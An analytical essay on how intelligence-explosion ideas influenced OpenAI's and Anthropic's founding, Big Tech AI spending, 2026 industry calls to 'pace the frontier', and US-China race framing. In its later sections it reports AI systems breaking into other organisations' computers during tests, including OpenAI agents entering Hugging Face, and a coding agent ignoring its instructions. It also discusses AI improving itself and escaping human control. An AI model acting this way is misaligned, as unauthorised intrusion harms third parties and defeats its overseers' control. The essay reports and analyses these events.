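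But in the surviving emails from 2015, the danger is that one company will control general AI, and there is no discussion of AI that improves itself. The explosion comes up clearly on 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, when Musk forwarded an email that criticised the company's plan to publish its research and linked to Scott Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in capability. In that case, sharing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe system. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though openness was good for recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

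The idea of an intelligence explosion therefore had a documented effect on OpenAI's attitude to secrecy, while its effect on the founding is an inference, though a reasonable one. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. Monopolies in search or software do not usually make anyone a dictator, so people who expected general AI to do that must have thought its first owner would gain something like a decisive strategic advantage, even if they did not spell out how.

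There are less flattering explanations, which can be true at the same time. Mallaby thinks that Musk wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century and needed a new plan after failing to buy DeepMind. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. He was suing OpenAI at the time, and his account gives Altman, who wrote the first email, a very small role. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk also acknowledged in court that his own AI company, xAI, is a for-profit. That weakens the idea that he objected to companies building AI for money.

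### Staff and money

The sense of mission also made hiring cheaper. OpenAI offered its founding team $175,000 each, and raised that by $100,000 the day after the launch because Altman had heard that DeepMind was preparing huge counteroffers. Altman told Musk that the team was not worried, since DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding researchers about $1.25 million a year, and was paying $800,000 to another researcher OpenAI hoped to hire.

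Matching Facebook's offer for a team of ten would have cost about $12.5 million a year. A rich investor could have paid that, but would have asked where the product was, as Thiel's partners asked Hassabis. Musk did not ask, at least at first. He told Brockman to announce a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and promised to cover whatever others did not. He eventually gave about $38 million, according to Fortune (2026).

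Safety funders came in later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said it expected the partnership to matter more than the money. OpenAI was already more than a year old, so the grant cannot explain why it was founded, although critics often cite the grant as proof that the safety movement built OpenAI. The money may have helped OpenAI survive. It came to $10 million a year, half of what Musk had been giving at his usual rate of $5 million a quarter, and he stopped his payments in August 2017 during a fight over control of the company.

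Judging by one trial exhibit, the grant also gave OpenAI a reason not to commercialise. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, Musk's chief of staff, reported hearing from Altman that Karnofsky was irked by the plan for a for-profit company and might give more if OpenAI remained a non-profit. That account is third-hand, and OpenAI created a for-profit arm anyway. By then Musk, too, thought a non-profit might have been the wrong choice, because it lacked urgency and DeepMind was moving fast. In January 2018 he warned that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

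The trial's exhibits are more useful than its verdict for the history of OpenAI, because the verdict did not settle what the founders had owed one another. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). An antitrust question about OpenAI's and Microsoft's fundraising remained open. Musk said he would appeal and complained that the court had not ruled on the merits, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

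### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders said they wanted to put safety first. Karen Hao, who interviewed people around them, accepts this but adds other reasons. Dario Amodei and his colleagues thought Altman had decided on the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance while pretending to consult them. They also wanted control. Someone who left with Amodei told Hao they had to hurry, because the cost of training a leading model kept rising and a new company would soon be unable to compete.

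Of the three companies, Anthropic has the clearest ties to AI safety. Its founders had worked on safety professionally, and wealthy supporters of the safety movement, including Tallinn, supplied its early money. It is hard to imagine the same people founding the same company without the idea that advanced AI could be catastrophic. But OpenAI was already selling GPT-3 when Anthropic was founded, so Anthropic did not start the race between companies. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. If it had released Claude that summer, the rush that followed ChatGPT might have begun some months earlier.

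The stronger criticism is that Anthropic's founders sped up AI before they left OpenAI. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and four of Anthropic's future founders co-wrote the January 2020 paper on scaling laws. Hao's account of how this started is the best evidence that safety research itself, rather than a general worry about AI, sped up the technology. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams was developing RLHF, the method of training models on human judgements, and had used it to teach a simple simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted a model that could discuss human values with people. GPT-1, which his colleague Alec Radford had built, looked promising but was too weak, so Amodei's safety researchers helped to train larger versions.

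The larger versions then helped OpenAI raise money for their successors. When Microsoft was considering its first investment in OpenAI, Bill Gates was the last senior sceptic. He wanted an AI model that could digest books and help with research. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle and showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the deal to go ahead. Microsoft paid for a supercomputer, which Amodei's team used to train GPT-3.

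Amodei argued at the time that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay release, using its lead to make the models safe. His team also expected another company to try the same thing soon. A third argument was that if AI developed slowly while chips piled up, someone would eventually use all that hardware at once, making progress dangerously abrupt. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, later judged that avoiding such a jump was more beneficial than all the extra safety work a slower pace would have allowed.

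Critics in the safety community find this unconvincing, partly because the team published its methods, and a company that wants a long lead has little reason to tell its rivals how to catch up. Christiano was also defending work he had taken part in. For the founding histories, though, the most important question is whether another company really was about to do the same.

### What the rivals were doing

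Much of the technology came from people with no interest in an intelligence explosion. In 2017 Google researchers looking for a better way to translate text published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since. Google's BERT, the model that worried Microsoft, followed in 2018. As early as September 2016, Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million to promote its cloud service. By February 2020 Microsoft had trained its own language model with 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), more than ten times as many as GPT-2.

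GPT-3, released in the summer of 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Huawei had a model with about 200 billion in 2021, and Microsoft and Nvidia had one with 530 billion by the end of that year. These companies had all seen GPT-3 work, so the short gap does not show that they would have built such large models without it.

Hao's reporting suggests that established technology companies would have been slow to commit to large models. After GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders adopted the idea only after ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Facebook asked for similar resources and did not get them. In China, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large models to their research without reorganising around them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team there could have raised a billion dollars for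 such a model without explaining exactly what it would be good for.

DeepMind had the money and the ambition but underestimated the importance of scale, which put it behind for a time, according to the LessWrong review. Geoffrey Irving joined from OpenAI in October 2019 with a memo arguing for bigger language models, but the lab decided to spend more on them only after seeing GPT-3. Mallaby says DeepMind remained fairly relaxed about OpenAI until ChatGPT came out, when Hassabis told him "this is war".

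Hao concludes that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers and unusual beliefs, would have bet on scale when it did. Her evidence is good, but it doesn't show what the other companies would have done without OpenAI, because they were cautious while OpenAI was running the experiment for them. If OpenAI had never existed, Sutskever might have stayed at Google, which invented the transformer and had far more chips. He could have argued for scale there, inside the richest company in the field. But Dean lost that argument in 2020, and Sutskever might have lost it too.

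OpenAI did not set out to scale up language models either. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote that the field lacked key ideas, which came from top people, and that large computer clusters were useful but less important. By August 2017 he and Brockman thought the data centre they needed might cost $100 million by itself. A different laboratory founded in 2015 for the same reasons might have spent its money on robots or games and never tried a giant language model.

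ChatGPT had more obvious substitutes. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay in 2016, and users soon taught it to post abuse, which helps explain why large companies became nervous about releasing them. Meta nonetheless opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, had left Google after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. His start-up, Character.AI, opened its own chatbot to the public that September. Neither release caused a panic at Google. ChatGPT was better and more widely useful, but once companies could buy access to a model like GPT-3, somebody was likely to produce a good general chatbot within a year or so.

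### Which steps had a replacement

The table gives a judgement of how much later someone else would have taken each step, assuming the earlier steps had already happened.

| Step | Who took it | Likely wait for a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| First investment in a company aiming at general AI, 2010 | Thiel | Two or three years |
| A well-funded rival to Google's laboratories, 2015 | Musk and Altman | Hard to say, possibly more than five years |
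| The transformer, 2017 | Google | No wait, since safety writing played no part |
| A language model a hundred times the size of GPT-2, 2020 | OpenAI | One to five years |
| Training on human judgements | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind | One or two years |
| A chatbot good enough to alarm Google, 2022 | OpenAI | About a year |

The estimated delay is short for training on human judgements, because customers would have complained about rude and unreliable models and companies would have found some way to correct them. It is long for the rival laboratory and the bet on scale, because both needed someone willing to spend heavily on AI before there was anything to sell. Microsoft was worried enough about Google to pay for a rival in 2019, but it invested in a laboratory that already existed and that, by Nadella's account, nobody else would fund.

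### How many years

One sensible way to estimate how much the idea of an intelligence explosion sped up the AI race is to ask how much later the rush of spending and product launches that began in early 2023, after ChatGPT, would have started if nobody had written about such an explosion or the danger of losing control of one. This scenario assumes that people still try to build general AI, as Hassabis would have done.

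Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that a laboratory much like OpenAI would have appeared around 2015 anyway, perhaps because Musk wanted to beat Google, and that the rush would then have come on time. If no such laboratory appears, the rush comes a year late with probability 0.25, three years late with probability 0.4, five years late with probability 0.25 and eight years late with probability 0.1. The average delay in that case is

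0.25 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5 years.

Multiplying by the 75 per cent chance that it applies gives about 2.6 years.

These probabilities are judgements, and other people could reasonably choose different ones. A defender of the safety writers might put the chance of a similar laboratory at 50 per cent, and think that otherwise Google or Microsoft would have needed only one year (probability 0.5), two (0.35) or four (0.15). A critic who trusts Hao's account might put the chance of a similar laboratory at only 10 per cent, and the delay otherwise at one year (0.1), three (0.3), five (0.35) or eight (0.25).

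| | Defender | Middle | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a similar laboratory anyway | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Average delay if there is none (years) | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| Expected acceleration (years) | 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.3 |

An acceleration of one to four years seems about right, with two or three years the best single guess. The estimate depends heavily on the chance that somebody would have funded a second DeepMind. Raising that chance from 25 to 50 per cent, with everything else as in the middle column, cuts the expected acceleration from 2.6 years to 1.75. The eight-year possibility matters less, because dropping it and sharing its probability among the other dates lowers the middle estimate only to about 2.3 years.

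The idea of an intelligence explosion probably brought today's models forward by less time than it brought forward the rush to build them. If companies that started later had made up half the delay by now, the middle estimate of the models' gain would be about 1.3 years. But those companies might have made up almost none of the delay, because a smaller industry would have had fewer researchers and less money to improve its methods.

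### Researchers and their readers

Most of OpenAI's founders were at most readers of AI safety writing. Musk and Altman knew Bostrom's book but drew a conclusion from it that many safety researchers did not share. Alexander criticised OpenAI's openness within a week of its launch, while Tegmark counted the company's creation as good news in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Bostrom influenced the founding indirectly, and the effect depended on how Musk and Altman chose to act on his argument.

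Safety researchers had their largest direct effect later, inside OpenAI, through RLHF and the scaling of GPT. They worked there with people who had other motives. Radford was mainly interested in language models, Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scale, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to attempt the most ambitious project possible. If Amodei and his circle had never joined, the others might have taken six months to two years longer to reach something like GPT-3. That is a guess, but the delay should be shorter than if the idea of an intelligence explosion had never existed, since OpenAI would still exist in this scenario.

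The papers that now advise governments on an intelligence explosion appeared years after all three laboratories had opened, so they cannot have caused the laboratories' founding.

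## What sets the pace of the companies: sales, investors or ideas

When OpenAI opened in 2015 it had nothing to sell, so its founders had to attract staff and money with their beliefs. The leading laboratories now have paying customers and rent computing power from some of the richest companies. The idea of an intelligence explosion could therefore have helped to start the race between companies but have little to do with its speed today. Or it could matter more now than it did then, because the people it persuades have far more money to spend.

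### Spending and revenue

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres, chips and other capital projects in 2025. By spring 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Tom's Hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks what the four companies told investors as the year went on.

| Planned spending for 2026, in billions of dollars | January | July | October |
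|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

In the third quarter alone, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Based on the totals in *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), they invested 64 cents of every dollar of operating cash in the first nine months of 2025 and more than 99 cents in the same months of 2026. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent over $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Bank of America thinks the largest cloud companies could spend $1.16 trillion in 2027 and run about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall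 Street trema* (2026).

The laboratories' revenue has grown even faster, from a much lower base. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). These figures come from its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the second. OpenAI publishes less. Its chief financial officer said that annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. If so, the two companies' combined revenue is about $137 billion a year.

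Most of Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 came from a change in the accounting value of its securities, rather than from spending on a distant goal. Convertible notes and similar securities rose in value as investors valued the company more highly, which added $72.4 billion to the loss, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). In the second quarter Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950 a year before.

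The AI business is harder to call unproven than it was in 2025, but spending is still far ahead of sales. Amazon's cloud business took in about $13 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier, while Amazon's capital spending in that quarter was $75.8 billion. Data centres earn money for years, so the comparison doesn't prove that Amazon is overspending. But it does mean that the decision to spend depends on a forecast, and ideas about AI's future can influence that forecast.

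### What executives tell investors

Executives most often explain the spending by saying that customers are waiting for capacity. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts in October 2025 that the company was making money from new capacity as fast as it could add it. A year later Amazon's cloud sales were growing by 39 per cent a year, and sales of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, by 48 per cent. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Jassy and his counterparts at Microsoft would have given the same explanation even if nobody had ever written about an intelligence explosion.

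They also talk about the danger of building too little. On an earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai said that, for Google, the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. A company can face this problem without racing to superintelligence. Economists call it the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to decide how many papers to buy before knowing how many people will want one.

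Suppose a unit of computing capacity costs 1 and brings in 1.5 if customers use it. A company then misses a profit of 0.5 on each unit customers want but it hasn't built. It loses only 0.4 on each unit customers don't use, because it can put that unit to a less valuable use. The company should keep building until the chance that demand exceeds its capacity falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44 per cent. If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 300 units, it should build 211.

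Now suppose customers who can't get capacity take the rest of their business to a rival, so each missing unit costs 1.2. The company should then build until the chance of a shortage is 25 per cent, which means 250 units. Fear of losing customers has raised spending by 18 per cent, without any expectation of superintelligence.

If there is a one-in-ten chance of an intelligence explosion, after which demand for computing has no practical limit, the company's best choice rises to 267 units, about 7 per cent more than without that chance. If the company puts the chance above one in four, the risk of a shortage stays above 25 per cent however much it builds, so its best choice is to build as much as it can finance. That threshold depends on the loss on each idle unit. If the loss is only 0.1, the threshold drops to about 8 per cent.

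All these numbers are invented, but they help make sense of a remark by Mark Zuckerberg. In October 2025 he told analysts that Meta should build capacity early to be ready if the most optimistic forecasts about superintelligence came true. If superintelligence took longer, he said, Meta could use the extra computing in its main business. He was saying, in effect, that Meta would lose little by building too early, and an executive who believes that can justify enormous spending with only slight faith in superintelligence. He may be too optimistic, since chips lose value quickly as better ones arrive.

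Of the three arguments, Zuckerberg's depends most clearly on the idea of an intelligence explosion. Superintelligence could arrive gradually, but a few months earlier he had written that Meta was seeing glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves. Without such ideas he would probably still have spent heavily on AI to sell advertising, but it is hard to see why he would have prepared for the most optimistic case.

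### Orders from the laboratories

Some of the demand that cloud companies report to investors comes from AI labs. Anthropic's S-1 lists computing contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others totaling roughly $637 billion. Cloud companies count a large order from Anthropic as customer demand on their earnings calls, whatever Anthropic's reasons for placing it.

Those reasons include something close to an intelligence explosion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the filing in detail and concludes that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or getting its AI to build better AI. He adds that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A word count of Amazon's earnings calls would find "customers" and "capacity" but miss this belief, which is behind some of the orders.

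Anthropic might have arrived at part of this plan without ideas from philosophers. Every software company wants its programmers to get more done, and a company that sells a coding assistant will naturally use it to write its own code. But the claim that a company must use its AI to build better AI or be beaten goes further than the ordinary wish to save on salaries.

The warnings in the filing are weaker evidence of belief. Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", in a 93-page section on risk. As CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* points out, companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks, and they have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might go wrong. Anthropic's section is still unusually long, since SpaceX's took only 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for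 Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger and makes Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. If he is right, the filing presents the potential gains to investors as part of the company's plan, but the danger as a legal disclaimer.

We can roughly estimate how much of this year's spending depends on the prospect of self-improving AI. If Anthropic's contracts ran for six years, they would come to about $106 billion a year, and OpenAI might order the same amount. If both companies would cut their orders by a third without that prospect, and Meta would cut its $140 billion by a third, spending would fall by about $117 billion, or 16 per cent of the total for the four companies. With cuts of a tenth it would fall by 5 per cent, and with cuts of a half by 24 per cent.

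Nobody has measured these cuts. The estimate is probably too high in one respect, because the laboratories also rent from smaller companies and part of their rent pays for electricity and profit. It may be too low in another, because if one company spent less, its rivals might feel safe spending less too. Even with the largest cuts, the four would spend about $550 billion this year, a third more than in 2025.

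### Shareholders and founders

Shareholders were pushing hard for AI in 2023, when they punished Google for a chatbot's mistake, but they are less sure now. The four companies together lost nearly $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Alphabet's shares fell by 13 per cent. Its search business had slowed, and its managers admitted that AI answers did not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. Microsoft's shares hardly moved, and it was the only one of the four with cash left over after its investments.

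None of the four announced a retreat in response, which suggests that stock market pressure is not the main reason they keep going. At Meta and Alphabet the founders hold most of the votes, so they can ignore other shareholders. Anthropic's seven co-founders will keep 50.1 per cent of the company's votes. Where a few people have this much control, their private beliefs about superintelligence matter more than they would in an ordinary public company.

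But Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling founder, and they account for more than half of the planned spending. Amazon plans to spend the most and justifies it by the needs of its cloud customers. Executives evidently don't need to believe in superintelligence to spend $200 billion a year, although that belief may motivate some of their customers.

### A fund built on the idea

In late 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into an investment by launching a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, which has the same name as his essay. His partner was Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI. They began with about $225 million from backers including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026). Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the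 ‘Nostradamus of AI’* gives the starting sum as $100 million.

The fund's bets on chips, electricity and data centres gained 193 per cent after fees in 2025 and another 439 per cent in the first half of 2026. Aschenbrenner had borrowed so much that he held about four dollars of shares for every dollar of capital. When AI hardware shares fell in July, his banks demanded more collateral, and he had to sell most of the fund's public shares to a rival, Citadel. The fund lost 67 per cent that month. Its assets fell from a peak of $45 billion to around $10 billion, according to Singh (2026), in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse*. Entrepreneur reports a fall from $30 billion to $8 billion.

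The higher peak equals about 20 days of the four big companies' spending in the third quarter. Gains and borrowed money made up most of that peak. A company gets money when it sells new shares or when a fund invests in it privately, but not when a fund buys its shares from another investor.

At the end of September the fund reported $1.58 billion of public holdings. About two thirds of that was the value of shares on which it held call options, which give the right to buy shares later at a fixed price and cost much less than the shares. It owned only about $533 million of shares, which the four companies spend in less than six hours.

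Its indirect influence is harder to measure. If a fund bids up the price of a small company's shares, the company can raise money on better terms. The fund owned $441 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power, and buying on that scale may well have had this effect. Returns of several hundred per cent also draw attention to the theory behind them, and other investors may have copied the fund's investments without reading the essay.

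The crash was a crude test of whether the fund's money influenced the four big spenders. The fund lost most of its power to buy shares in a few days, but the four companies' plans barely changed between July and October. This tells us little about the influence of Aschenbrenner's ideas, because the essay was still in circulation.

Even this fund made bets that an ordinary investor might have made. In a letter to investors dated 24 November, Aschenbrenner wrote that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI, was beginning, and forecast that the big laboratories could together reach more than $1 trillion in annual revenue by the end of 2027. The revenue forecast doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. If OpenAI and Anthropic both grew by 45 per cent a quarter, as Anthropic did in a third quarter that Mowshowitz found disappointing, five more quarters would take them from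 $137 billion to about $880 billion. Companies rarely keep up such growth for long, but an investor could bet on it from the sales figures alone.

### The calls to slow down

People who take an intelligence explosion seriously expect dangers as well as rewards, so the idea should be able to slow companies down. In 2026 several companies said they wanted to slow down.

A July letter from staff called for "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase that company leaders soon adopted. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that swarms of AI agents (programs that act on their own) could take over the internet in as little as six months. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises the three steps he proposed. AI companies would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree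 on safety standards and limits, and governments would then seek a global agreement, especially with China.

Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had responded by endorsing a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged to match Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Three days later, however, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

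Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of the leading start-ups could in theory slow down at any time, but they list three obstacles. Competition had produced much of the companies' progress, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the White House did not want to lose its lead over China.

OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in August, according to Axios. In late September, after a further incident during training, it suspended other work in which its most capable models used tools and dropped the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman also called a public listing in 2026 "ill-advised". Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record.

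Eleven days after the listing, Amodei published a second essay, announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on that post adds that the essay describes other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safe.

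techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* is scornful. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and nobody outside will see the new one. The S-1 had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, which it described as a way to protect the model from theft. Meanwhile Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models ten days before the listing, so nothing it was selling that season arrived late. Even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

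The delay is also small compared with how much the work has sped up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Anthropic has stopped only one kind of work, but even if it stopped all progress for six weeks out of 26 and worked at double speed for the other 20, it would get 54 per cent further than in 26 weeks at the old speed.

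The delay did not visibly worry investors. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. But the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy them, and they were also recovering from a fall the week before.

The September essay may have had more effect on other companies' shares. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) reports that remarks by Amodei and Altman fed investors' worries about a slowdown, and in October the shares of Nebius and IREN, which rent out computing power, fell by 35 and 41 per cent. Investors had also begun to worry about debt and weak forecasts, so we can't say how much of the fall the calls for restraint caused.

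### Arguments or incidents

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, mostly during the companies' own tests. Perhaps the companies slowed down because of these embarrassments and would have ignored essays alone.

OpenAI's pauses fit that explanation best. They followed the incidents within weeks. When the company halted GPT-6.1 Astra, it said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company that had never heard of an intelligence explosion would still have good reason not to sell software that breaks into other people's systems. Airlines ground aircraft for similarly ordinary safety reasons, and Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security,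 suggests judging AI companies as we judge airlines, by whether they avoid crashes.

Some of the restraint came before July, so it can't have been a response to disclosures made that month or later. In January Hassabis and Amodei said they would welcome a pause if everyone joined in. By Amodei's account, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a good part of a lead of several months. Around June it pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. But a company can delay a release because of what a model can already do, without any theory about what comes next, and the June pledge required nothing of Anthropic unless its rivals joined in.

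Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident caused the November delay. That rules out an undisclosed accident as the cause, but the summer's events may still have influenced him, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins of its own in July. Besides caution, Anthropic has a commercial motive to improve security, because most of its value lies in models that a thief could copy.

One of Anthropic's new rules is harder to explain by accidents or business. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei also wants Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, to address the worry that AI could begin to improve itself and escape human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. No customer asked for Anthropic's rule, and a company worried about break-ins would improve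 its security and supervision first. A wait like this makes sense mainly to someone worried about an intelligence explosion.

The rule is therefore the best evidence that the idea can slow a company down, but the slowdown is very small. The rule does not restrict sales, it exempts work on safety and security, and Anthropic decides which research is exempt. techtrenches.dev compares it to its author's written instructions for coding agents, which one agent ignored twice.

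Arguments and incidents also strengthened each other. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face but did little tangible damage. Someone who expected AI to improve slowly could have treated the break-in as a fault to fix. In September, Amodei used it to argue that more capable systems behaving in the same way could do far more harm, an argument that depends on expecting rapid progress. But he had worried about rapid progress for years, and before the summer the leading laboratories had never all backed a slower pace on the same day. The incidents probably explain the timing of the calls, while the idea of rapid progress explains why company heads asked the whole field to slow down instead of promising better security.

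A company can speed up by itself, but the people asking for restraint kept finding that slowing down was different. In October Mowshowitz read the S-1 as saying that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would pace its development only alongside the rest of the industry. The six-week delay went a little beyond that. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic hopes to set an example of responsible practice by staying near the front, but that this encourages others to race towards superintelligence too.

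Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman published one of their own, calling for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". OpenAI's founders had once feared that Google would build general AI first, and some of them were now asking for a limit on everyone. Amodei still rejected a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, and his first reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

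## Did the framing reach governments, and would they have raced without it?

In rejecting a halt, Amodei assumes that authoritarian governments, above all China's, want to build powerful AI first. American officials have said much the same for almost a decade. At first they feared that a rising rival would overtake the United States in trade and military technology. Under President Biden, some also feared that China would build general AI first and gain a permanent lead. Under President Trump, several of their successors dismissed that idea but kept talking about a race. Because the framing was weak in Washington, then strong, then weaker again, the American government is a better test case than any company.

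### Before the framing took hold

In 2017 China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed at once. According to Transformer, a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. They had reason to worry, because China was a rival and AI had obvious commercial and military uses.

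American companies soon found the plan useful. Zuckerberg and others warned about Chinese competitors, and AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* identifies the technology industry and the defence establishment as the loudest promoters of the race story. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military on AI. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said that either "we" would own AI or China and Russia would. Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that put new technology into warfare fastest would win.

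The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million. Wang's argument to Congress concerned how quickly an army adopts technology, which is closer to Ding's theory of diffusion than to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage.

Some scholars put more weight on the state than on industry as the source of the "AI Cold War" story, though on either view the people telling it in those years were not philosophers. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the academic and policy literature and concludes that officials and policy commentators largely drive the story because they see AI's military uses as central to national security.

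American intelligence officials heard a version of the framing that included general AI five years before the chip controls, but it does not seem to have persuaded them. In 2017 Sam Altman told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer relays. One official later concluded that he was using the claim as a sales pitch. OpenAI got its billions from Microsoft instead.

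Meanwhile the first Trump administration was already cutting Chinese technology companies off from American technology. The chronology in *Chip Controls* begins in May 2019, when the Commerce Department required a licence to sell any controlled American product to the telecommunications company Huawei or 68 of its affiliates, and said it would normally refuse one. The rule did not cover chips made in Taiwan. A year later the department closed much of that gap by extending a 1959 regulation, originally meant for the Soviet bloc, to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment. The dispute with Huawei was about telephone networks, not general AI.

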